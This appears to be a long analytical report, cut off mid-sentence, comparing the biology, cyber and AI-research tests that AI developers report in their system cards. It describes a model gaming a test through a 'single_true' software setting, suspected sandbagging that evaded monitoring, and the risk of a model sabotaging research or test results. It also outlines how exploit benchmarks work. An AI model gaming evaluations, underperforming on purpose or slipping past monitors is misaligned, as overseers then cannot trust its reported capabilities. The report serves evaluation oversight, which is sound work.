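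The open-ended version of ProtocolQA falls between a public test and a private one. OpenAI adapted 108 of FutureHouse's questions and had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them. This is the only one of the four tests on which GPT-6 Astra still scores below the expert level after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI published this more reassuring result alongside the other three.

OpenAI is considering retiring both private tests in the table because models may have saturated them. This is a little puzzling for TroubleshootingBench, because Astra's score of 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct, is close to its score on the VCT, which OpenAI does not call saturated. OpenAI refers to its earlier card for GPT-5.6 and adds no explanation. Scores may be near their ceiling because some questions are unanswerable as written or the grading rejects good answers, but outsiders can't check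 this without the questions.

For the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI uses no shared public test at all. It gives the model laboratory data and asks it to predict results that it hasn't seen:

- how well variants of a harmless virus shell, used in gene therapy, will assemble
- how single changes to a human protein will affect its function
- how well coronaviruses from bats can enter cells carrying the receptors of various mammals
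- which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria evolves alongside its host

GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's warning level on all four tests. In the first, the model receives 5,000 labelled sequences and ranks 1,100 others. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real one. The warning level was 0.600, and a simple baseline scored 0.288. The last three tests were new in the Astra card, and OpenAI calls their warning levels preliminary. It set them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts.

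Three of the four use unpublished data, so outsiders depend on the company to find its own mistakes. OpenAI retired an older test in which the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five. Each set contained exactly one such protein, a fact the test was meant to hide. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw by reading transcripts and disclosed it.

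The card also contains SecureBio's results for a pre-release version of Astra, which count as reported under the rules used here. After correction for refusals, Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT and 57.7% on the test's second version, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test it scored 65.9%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On World-Class Bio it scored 61.6%, below Sol's 67.6%. OpenAI later lowered Astra's World-Class Bio score to 59.2%, as Infobae reported, because Astra had been able to search the web and the comparison models had not.

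### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again divides its biology tests between the High and Critical thresholds. Scores seem to have changed little from the earlier model's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its benchmarks and no distinct step up in biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog thezvi, writes that results fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on net on the Critical ones. But Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements.

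Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI's own WMDP experiment makes this possible in principle, because Astra could underperform on instruction and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of it. But doing badly when told to is different from choosing to, and there are duller explanations for a slight fall. One is a change in refusals. Another is the size of the tests. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

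margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Astra this gives about 5 points either way on the VCT, 8 on TroubleshootingBench, 9 on ProtocolQA and 12 on the test of tacit knowledge. Comparing two models on identical questions is somewhat more precise than these margins imply, but a drop of two or three points would still be weak evidence of anything.

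The new biology tests in the GPT-6.2 card continue the move away from public tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, identifies three he hadn't seen before. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, it develops new computational methods for biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In the third, Sequitur has the model carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. OpenAI describes the first two as internal and exploratory.

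### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic reported the widest set of biology tests in Epoch AI's review, with ten for Claude Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic gave more detail about each test. Anthropic reported the VCT and all four LAB-Bench subsets, along with private tests that included long-form virology tasks and a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon.

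Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest flagship, on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. According to the review on thezvi, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants working on the virus problem, 13 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which of its ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second, higher biology threshold.

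A multiple-choice test could not have produced such findings, but they are very hard to compare with another company's. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. Epoch AI had a similar complaint about the acquisition trial for Opus 4. Anthropic set one warning level at five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the warning level at 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain in the card whether the scale went that high.

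Google DeepMind published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review. The company says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the company's first capability level for biological information. Mowshowitz couldn't interpret many of the scores in the report. In 2025, Google DeepMind supplemented its benchmarks with open-ended questions that experts graded. The public tests currently matter more for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because these tests measure skills relevant to the lower threshold, which OpenAI and Anthropic already treat as reached, at least as a precaution.

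Meta's and xAI's biology testing is the least clear. The Future of Life Institute's headings for Muse Spark don't show whether Meta used the VCT, ProtocolQA or its own tests. In June 2025, Epoch AI could find no published information on whether xAI tested for biological risk. The scores for Grok 4 came out later that year.

### Which tests say something about weapons risk

Epoch AI considers the VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP. The VCT covers practical knowledge needed to work with animal viruses, and its writers chose questions whose answers are hard to find online. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and was not designed to measure dangerous skills. Epoch AI objects to ProtocolQA because a real attacker could look up the correct version of a public protocol, and because planted errors may not resemble the ones people make. Epoch AI's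 reviewers found many WMDP questions closer to a science quiz than to laboratory work.

By this standard, OpenAI's omissions matter little. It reports the most informative test in the recommended format, and the three LAB-Bench subsets it leaves out could no longer distinguish leading models well in 2025. Google DeepMind's and xAI's altered forms of the VCT receive credit in the broad count, but they deprive the reader of more information than OpenAI's three omissions do. A WMDP score adds little to Google DeepMind's or xAI's row.

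Epoch AI's judgement is more than a year old and rests partly on its reviewers' impressions of sample questions. Epoch AI is also sceptical about the VCT. A model that beats virologists on written questions may still be unable to teach a novice to handle cells, and none of these tests measures whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory. Some experts think these physical obstacles matter most. Epoch AI replies that not all tacit knowledge is physical and that quite a few people already have access to laboratories. In its view, the 2025 evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they made the danger plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

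Trials in real laboratories could reduce this uncertainty, and OpenAI says further trials might change its view of whether Astra belongs at the High level. But they are expensive, and Epoch AI suggests running them perhaps every six months instead of for every model. Public benchmarks are available between trials, but Epoch AI observed that, outside the saturated ones, it was rare to know how one company's model would do on another company's test. The VCT is the main exception, so a developer that omits it, or reports only a modified version, removes the most useful biology comparison available.

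## Which cyber tests each developer reports

Cyber tests go out of date faster than biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test could still distinguish between leading models more than a year after its release. ExploitBench was among the hardest public hacking tests, but OpenAI reported a perfect score on it about four months after its release. The most common cyber tests of 2025 are now too easy for the best models, so a table of cyber tests has to include both the older tests and those released in 2026.

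### What the tests measure

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is code that uses it. A serious vulnerability usually receives a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) once it becomes public. Some cyber tests consist only of questions about attacks, while others require the model to write a working exploit.

| Test | Size | What counts as success | Highest known score |
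|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 1,987 questions | Choosing the correct answer from four | No recent score for cyber alone |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 beginners' challenges | Submitting the hidden text | Near the maximum |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level challenges | Submitting the hidden text | Near the maximum |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | Causing one of eight defined kinds of damage to a test copy | Unconfirmed |
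| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in open-source software | Triggering the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one | Unconfirmed |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in a browser component | Demonstrating up to 16 capabilities | 100%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in widely used software | Running unauthorised code by means of the intended flaw | 54.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| CWE-bench | Unconfirmed | Repairing the flaw | 71.0%, Gemini 4 Carbon |

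WMDP cyber is the computer-security part of the multiple-choice test described in the previous section. It measures knowledge, so a model could do well on it without being able to break into anything. InterCode-CTF and Cybench are both "capture the flag" tests, in which the flag is the hidden line of text. The challenges in InterCode-CTF come from a competition for school students. Those in Cybench come from four professional competitions, and the fastest human teams took between two minutes and about 25 hours to solve each one.

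Contest challenges are puzzles designed to have a solution, whereas CVE-Bench and CyberGym use flaws from real programs. In CyberGym, the model reads a description of a flaw and writes an input that triggers it. This input, called a proof of concept, shows that the flaw exists, but an attacker may not be able to do anything useful with it.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can develop exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark difficult enough to measure the model's abilities. Anthropic instead had the model search for unknown flaws, which gave impressive results that were hard to quantify. The two academic benchmarks came out soon afterwards.

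Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 now-fixed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has up to 300 turns to write an exploit. Software then checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. The lowest tiers require the model to reach and trigger the flaw, and the highest requires control of the whole V8 process, roughly equivalent to taking over a browser tab. Models get partial credit, so the test is informative even about those that never reach the highest tier.

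ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and projects from OSS-Fuzz, which automatically searches open-source software for bugs. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and normally has two hours. To succeed, it must run code with privileges it shouldn't have and return a freshly generated flag. A second AI model must also judge that the first used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

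The official rule counts only flags captured through the intended flaw, which can lower scores considerably. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw, so its score is 25.2% if every flag counts and 17.5% under the official rule. For Claude Opus 4.6 the counts were 36 and 15, so a developer that counted every flag could more than double a weak model's score.

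CWE-bench, from the company Collinear, measures whether a model can fix security flaws. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw. Fixing flaws is a defensive skill, so CWE-bench barely fits the definition of a dangerous-capability test, and a developer has little reason to hide a high score.

### The current table

The table below uses the same codes as the biology table. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it shows the September models because every cell for their November 2026 successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, would be "unconfirmed".

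| Developer | Model and date | Five older tests | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | CWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | WMDP in altered form, doubtful; others unconfirmed | Reported in launch post: 100% | Reported in launch post: 42.4% | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Reported in card | Reported in card | Unconfirmed |
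| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Reported at launch: 54.8% | Reported at launch: 71.0% |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Grok 4, 2025 | WMDP and Cybench reported; others unconfirmed | Not yet available | Not yet available | Not yet available |

OpenAI's two exploit scores come from its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The post refers readers to the system card for more detail on cyber testing, but whether the card repeats the scores is unconfirmed. They count as reported either way, though under STREAM's single-document rule OpenAI would get credit for them only if they were also in the card.

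Anthropic first published Mythos Preview's ExploitBench and ExploitGym results in a research blog post by Cheng and colleagues on May 22, 2026. Neither test existed when the model came out, so both cells in its column would be "not yet available" despite the later results. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had moved both tests into the system card, which lists them among the evaluations on which the model substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5.

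Google's scores come from its announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model's cybersecurity capabilities as state-of-the-art. The Indian Express article *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model for finding, fixing* quotes a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that gives the scores on ExploitGym and CWE-bench. It also gives a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in real software.

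Companies write launch posts to attract customers, so a low score, or one that had hardly changed since the last model, would be unlikely to appear in one. OpenAI mentions its perfect ExploitBench score in the second paragraph of its post, next to its mathematics results. If developers report public tests in launch posts instead of cards, the results they publish may skew toward flattering ones.

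### OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench set, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that the perfect score might be inflated, because all 41 flaws in the set are historical and a model may have read about them, or about exploits for them, during training. The company therefore built a private set, "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)", from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

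Memorisation is one possible reason both models did so much worse on the recent flaws. Recent flaws may also be harder to exploit because the surrounding software has better defences. The scoring may differ too. OpenAI describes the private results as rates of arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses), whereas the public test also gives credit for lesser capabilities. Sol's 78.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 41 flaws, so it is presumably an average over repeated attempts or over the 16 capabilities. If it includes partial credit, the difference in scoring explains some of the gap between the two sets.

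The private set also shows how saturation can hide progress. Astra got the maximum score on the public test, where it leads Sol by 21.5 points. On the private set's recent flaws, it leads by 33.5 points and succeeds about seven times as often. But the private set contains only 20 vulnerabilities, according to Fortune (2026). With 20 independent items, a score of 39% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Fortune also calls the set just "ExploitBench", so someone recording scores from news reports could easily list OpenAI's private result under the public test.

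OpenAI's launch post also includes ExploitGym scores that could be mistaken for capability results. In a table of alignment results, Astra scores 0.0% on an "ExploitGym honeypot" and 100.0% on "Impossible ExploitGym". OpenAI used these versions to see whether the model would attack targets outside its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Because they test behaviour rather than capability, only the 42.4% in the cybersecurity table belongs in the cell.

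None of the public exploit tests comes very close to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra was the company's first model to reach. According to the system card, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the testers tell the model where the flaw is, and in the standard set-up of ExploitGym they also switch off some of the target's defences. OpenAI had experts test the harder abilities directly. They found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers and gain higher privileges on hardened operating systems.

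Relying on private evidence seems reasonable here, because unknown vulnerabilities stop being unknown once they are published. During the test on recent flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. In earlier cards, OpenAI also used a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model must carry out an entire operation. This tests planning and persistence, which a test built on single flaws can't measure.

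In the post, OpenAI also reports results on SRE-Bench and SEC-bench Pro. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. It scored 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI and Google both report results on SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra lists an ExploitBench score of 70% for Claude Opus 5 but leaves the cells for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 empty. OpenAI had evidently read the Fable 5.1 card, since its footnotes cite the card for other tests. That card also reports an ExploitBench score for Mythos 5.1. An innocent explanation is that Fable and Mythos have different safeguards and OpenAI had no score for Fable itself. Either way, the only Anthropic model with a score next to Astra's is Opus 5, which does worse on this test than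 Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra separates the cyber evaluations that informed the Critical assessment from "additional informational assessments". It also includes work by outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, found the cyber tests hard to interpret but thought they showed a moderate improvement.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is the only developer confirmed to have included both 2026 exploit tests in a system card. In the same card, it reports two tests named after their targets, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. These appear to be Anthropic's own evaluations on public software, and so private substitutes for public tests. ExploitGym also draws on OSS-Fuzz, but a model's result on Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test does not establish how it would score on ExploitGym.

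Anthropic gave the most prominence for Mythos 5.2 to a private test called CVE Rediscovery. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1. These percentages come without the underlying counts, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities each model found.

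In a footnote, Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber evaluations. The main text therefore features the test on which the new model clearly improved. This selective emphasis makes the model look more dangerous, and a reader who missed the footnote would overestimate the progress. Anthropic did not conceal the other results, though, because the footnote discloses them in general terms.

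Anthropic has also made one of its own tests public. In May 2026 it published the software and data for SCONE-bench, which it built with the research programme MATS. The model looks for flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) and tries to steal the money in a simulation. Its score is the amount of simulated money it steals. The version that Cheng and colleagues used has 12 real exploits, all reported after the tested models' training data ended. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. It was also the only model to exploit every contract, so in that sense it saturated the test on the day Anthropic released it.

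This makes SCONE-bench similar to OpenAI's set of recent vulnerabilities, except that other developers can run it. It must be updated constantly, because current vulnerabilities will be in next year's training data. A public test that changes every few months is hard to track in a table, where each cell would need to record which version the developer used.

### Google DeepMind

In its 2025 cards, Google DeepMind relied on a private set of "key skills" challenges, which test separate abilities an attacker would need. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Google named three external tests and gave a score for each. Two of them also appear in OpenAI's post. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Google ran all three tests without guardrails, so refusals should not have lowered the scores.

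The announcement's other evidence is much harder to use. Google's Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than an unnamed "large frontier model" from another lab. Wiz, Google's cloud security platform, reported that Carbon scored highest in its tests of attacking websites. In Google's internal tests, Carbon produced secure code more than twice as often as its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. All three claims come from within Google, which sells the model.

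Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on cybersecurity. Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's, but Argon's results still need a separate column. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) that the report compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example concerns flattery of users rather than hacking, but the complaint is relevant to any test tracked across models, because changing the comparison model can hide a drop in score as effectively as omitting the result.

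### Meta and xAI

Meta wrote and published CyberSecEval, a collection of cyber tests that any developer can run, so it counts as a public test under the definitions used here. But the Future of Life Institute's entry for Llama 4 did not name any test, so it's unclear how much of the collection Meta used for that model.

*Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta assessed the cyber risk of Muse Wonder, its newest flagship model, and promised a full safety report soon. The published chart shows how often the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates don't measure ability, so they can't fill any of the cells in Meta's row, though the full report may.

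xAI's row rests on Grok 4, for which the company reported WMDP and Cybench. It has released newer models since then. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on November 10, 2026, and that Musk described its evaluation results as improving without giving any scores.

Cybench and WMDP were reasonable choices in 2025, but even perfect scores on both would not show whether a flagship model released in late 2026 could write any of the exploits in ExploitGym. If xAI's next model card reports only these two tests, its coverage will look respectable against a list of older tests but poor against one that includes the 2026 tests.

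### Tests on part of the set

Some developers run a public test without all of its challenges. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has reported CVE-Bench results on 34 of 40. Both count as altered forms. The effect on the score has a definite limit, because the missing challenges can at most have been all failures or all successes:

lowest full score = solved ÷ total

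highest full score = (solved + challenges left out) ÷ total

A model that solves all 35 Cybench challenges in the smaller set would score between 87.5% and 100% on the full set. A model that solves 17 of 34 CVE-Bench challenges has a reported score of 50%, but could score between 42.5% and 57.5% on the full set. Using a subset therefore matters most when two models have similar scores, or when a score is near a level that would lead to stronger safeguards.

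The most ordinary reason for leaving out challenges would be technical, since each one needs its own old software and servers, and a few may not work on a company's computers. A developer could also leave out the hardest challenges to keep its score low, or raise its score by leaving out the ones its model fails. If the card names the missing challenges, readers can check whether they are unusually hard. This is easy for Cybench, which reports how long human teams needed for every challenge.

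If the best models solve nearly every Cybench challenge, leaving out five barely changes the score, even if the choice of those five looks suspicious. A subset of ExploitGym deserves more attention because the test's 898 flaws come from three kinds of software, and a model may be much better at one kind than another.

### How far the exploit scores are comparable

ExploitGym is the closest thing to a shared cyber test in late 2026. Three of the five developers have reported results on it for a recent flagship model, and scores are still far from the maximum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have definitely reported results on ExploitBench, and Astra has scored 100% on it, so it can no longer show which future models are stronger.

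| Model | ExploitGym score | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% (15 of 898) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% (157 of 898) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | OpenAI's launch post |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI's launch post |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | OpenAI's launch post |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI's launch post |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.8% | Google's announcement |

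The 12.4-point gap between Astra and Carbon is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 898 flaws, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. On a test with 40 challenges, a score near 50% would have a margin of about 15 points either way.

Differences in set-up are a bigger worry. Anthropic's two results come from runs with a two-hour limit and some of the target's defences switched off. Whether OpenAI and Google used the same conditions is unconfirmed. OpenAI says it reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it favours OpenAI's models over rivals tested at a single setting. Each developer may also run its model with its own recommended software, so a score measures the model and software together.

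The two-hour limit in ExploitGym's standard rules is measured in clock time, so a model that generates text faster can try more ideas. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Mythos 5.1, so it might score higher without being any better at hacking. This may be acceptable for judging danger, since a real attacker would also benefit from the speed, but it makes the score depend partly on how much computing power a company gives its model during the test.

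Safeguards can also distort the comparison. OpenAI and Google tested their own models without them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mediasat reports that when those protections block a request to Fable 5.2, an earlier Opus model answers it. If someone tested Fable 5.1 through a similar system, the result would partly measure Opus. The 30.4% in OpenAI's table therefore needs checking against Anthropic's card before anyone uses it to rank the two companies.

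ExploitBench handled one of these problems better. Anthropic ran its own models but used the same software and number of turns as everyone else, and ExploitBench verified the results after Anthropic shared the full transcripts. Developers could do the same for ExploitGym with little extra work, and the results would be far more convincing than a number in a launch post.

The three companies that report ExploitGym are also the three whose security researchers contributed to it, alongside four universities and research institutes. Their involvement may explain why they adopted it so quickly. Meta and xAI's lack of involvement could also explain the gap in their rows, regardless of how their models would score, but it doesn't excuse them from running the test on future flagships.

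## Which autonomy and AI-research tests each developer reports

Unlike biology and cyber tests, which measure how much a model could help an attacker, tests of autonomy and AI research measure what it could do with little or no human help. They are proxies for the ability to work alone on a long task and the ability to speed up AI development, both of which would take months to observe directly.

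A model that can work alone could keep an attack going without supervision. Faster AI research could produce dangerous models before safety work catches up. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it on thezvi, also describes the risk that a model doing research inside the company could alter test results or plant flaws in research software. If those changes passed for ordinary work, they could weaken the safeguards on later models.

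OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes AI self-improvement a tracked category with capability thresholds, but lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research categories, for which the company was still developing tests. OpenAI therefore has little internal reason to report a test that measures only long independent work. Most of the public tests measure some of both AI-research ability and autonomy, because the model works alone for hours on an AI-research task.

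### How the public tests work

| Test | Task | Human reference | Score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven AI-research engineering problems | 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts | 0 for the starting program, 1 for a strong reference solution | None; a model can exceed 1 |
| MLE-bench | 75 past machine-learning competitions | The people who entered each competition | Share of competitions in which the model would have won a medal | 100% |
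| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 AI papers from scratch | Doctoral researchers, on three of the papers | Weighted share of a checklist | 100%; the researchers reached 41% |
| PostTrainBench | Giving small language models further training | The official tuned versions of such models | Average score on several benchmarks | 100% in principle; the official versions average 51.1% |
| METR's time horizon | Software and research tasks of widely varying length | The time skilled people need | Length of task the model completes half the time | Unreliable above 16 hours |

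METR published RE-Bench in late 2024. In one task the model must write a faster program for an AI chip, and in another it must repair a language model that someone has deliberately damaged. Each task has its own measure of success, so METR converts the results to a common scale:

normalised score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

If the starting program scores 40, the reference solution 60 and the model 55, the normalised score is 0.75. METR found that the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. An RE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret if the developer doesn't report the time limit, and a short limit favours the model.

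OpenAI created both MLE-bench and PaperBench. MLE-bench uses competitions from Kaggle, a website where entrants train models on supplied data to make the best predictions. Medals depend on rank, and in a large competition a bronze requires finishing in roughly the top tenth. Many winning solutions are online, so a model's training data may include them.

In PaperBench, the model reads a research paper and has to write the code and repeat the experiments without seeing the original code. Another AI model grades the work using checklists that the papers' authors helped write, which adds some grading error.

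The newest of the five, PostTrainBench, comes closest to the work of an AI company. It gives an agent ten hours on a single chip to improve a language model that has had only its basic training. *PostTrainBench* reports that the best agent averaged 23.2%, less than half the score of the models' official versions. But agents could beat human engineers on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own tuned version scored 67%. That agent dates from late 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the flagships of late 2026 can do.

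METR's time horizon is a summary of many tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Task length is the time a human needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that it can run unattended for four hours. In May 2026, METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

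Some cards also report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software that the model must fix. In 2025, Anthropic used the hardest problems, those likely to take a programmer more than an hour, as an early check on autonomy. Success on these showed that a model could do a few hours of programming, which is only a small part of research. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability in early 2026.

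### The current table

This table uses the same codes as the biology and cyber tables. OpenAI's entries are based on Mowshowitz's review of its card, and xAI's are based on the Future of Life Institute's findings, so both sets of entries still need to be checked against the developers' cards.

| Developer | Model and date | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | PostTrainBench | METR's time horizon |
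|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Altered form | Unconfirmed | Altered form | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
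| xAI | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Not yet available | Omitted |

This table is the emptiest of the three. Nobody has confirmed a score for any current flagship model on the published version of any of these tests.

OpenAI draws on public tests, but its results are not comparable with other developers'. Its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 lists four self-improvement tests, of which MLE-bench and PaperBench are public. The private ones are OpenAI PRs, in which the model reproduces code changes made by the company's staff, and OPQA, which covers problems that had delayed major OpenAI projects by at least a day.

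The card for GPT-6.2 Astra lists five such tests, including "MLE-Bench Revised" and "PostTrainBench Lite". In the revised MLE-bench, OpenAI ranks the model against reference solutions instead of the people who entered the competition, as in the original. The revision changes both the questions and the human reference, so a score of 60% on one version could correspond to almost any score on the other. It is unconfirmed how much PostTrainBench Lite differs from the original, though the name suggests a smaller or cheaper test.

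Developers can run four of the five tests themselves, all except METR's time horizon. OpenAI is confirmed to report two of those four on the broad count and none on the strict count. Both counts could rise, because OpenAI's card also has a section of "additional informational assessments" on self-improvement, which may include PaperBench or RE-Bench.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five developers known to have reported RE-Bench results. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven tasks and left out two because they need internet access. This is a plausible technical reason, since a company may not want a model under test to reach the open web. The effect of leaving them out on the score is less certain than it was for the hacking tests. A model that averages 0.8 on five tasks would average 0.57 on all seven if it made no progress on the other two, and 0.86 if it matched the reference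 solution on both. The average could be higher if it beat the reference solution, because RE-Bench has no maximum score. It is unconfirmed whether Google still uses these five tasks for Gemini 4.

Among the 2025 cards, Gemini 2.5 Pro's includes RE-Bench, and GPT-5.2's includes MLE-bench and PaperBench. If neither card includes another of these tests, the two companies had no tests in common, even though both had a threshold for AI research and reported public tests for it.

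Anthropic has mostly relied on other evidence. It tests its models on its own research tasks and has surveyed staff who use the models heavily about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. It also tracks general ability over time with a single measure, the AECI, named after Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. thezvi estimates that a five-point rise on the AECI corresponds to roughly double the chance of success on a given task. Mythos 5.2 scored almost five points higher than Mythos 5.1.

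Meta and xAI have reported the least. The Future of Life Institute found no AI-research test for Llama 4, which Meta released when it had no threshold for such research. Any results for Muse Wonder should appear in the safety report Meta has promised.

xAI can't give the same excuse for omitting autonomy tests, because its policy already covered loss of control when it released Grok 4.1. It has measured loss of control with MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure, but MASK tests behaviour and not capability. Whether the cards for xAI's newer models contain any of the five tests is unconfirmed.

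### From a score to a threshold

The thresholds for AI research concern what happens inside a company, which limits what any public test can contribute. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold by either fully automating the company's AI research or doubling the rate of progress.

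Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the steps follow one another, the whole speeds up by

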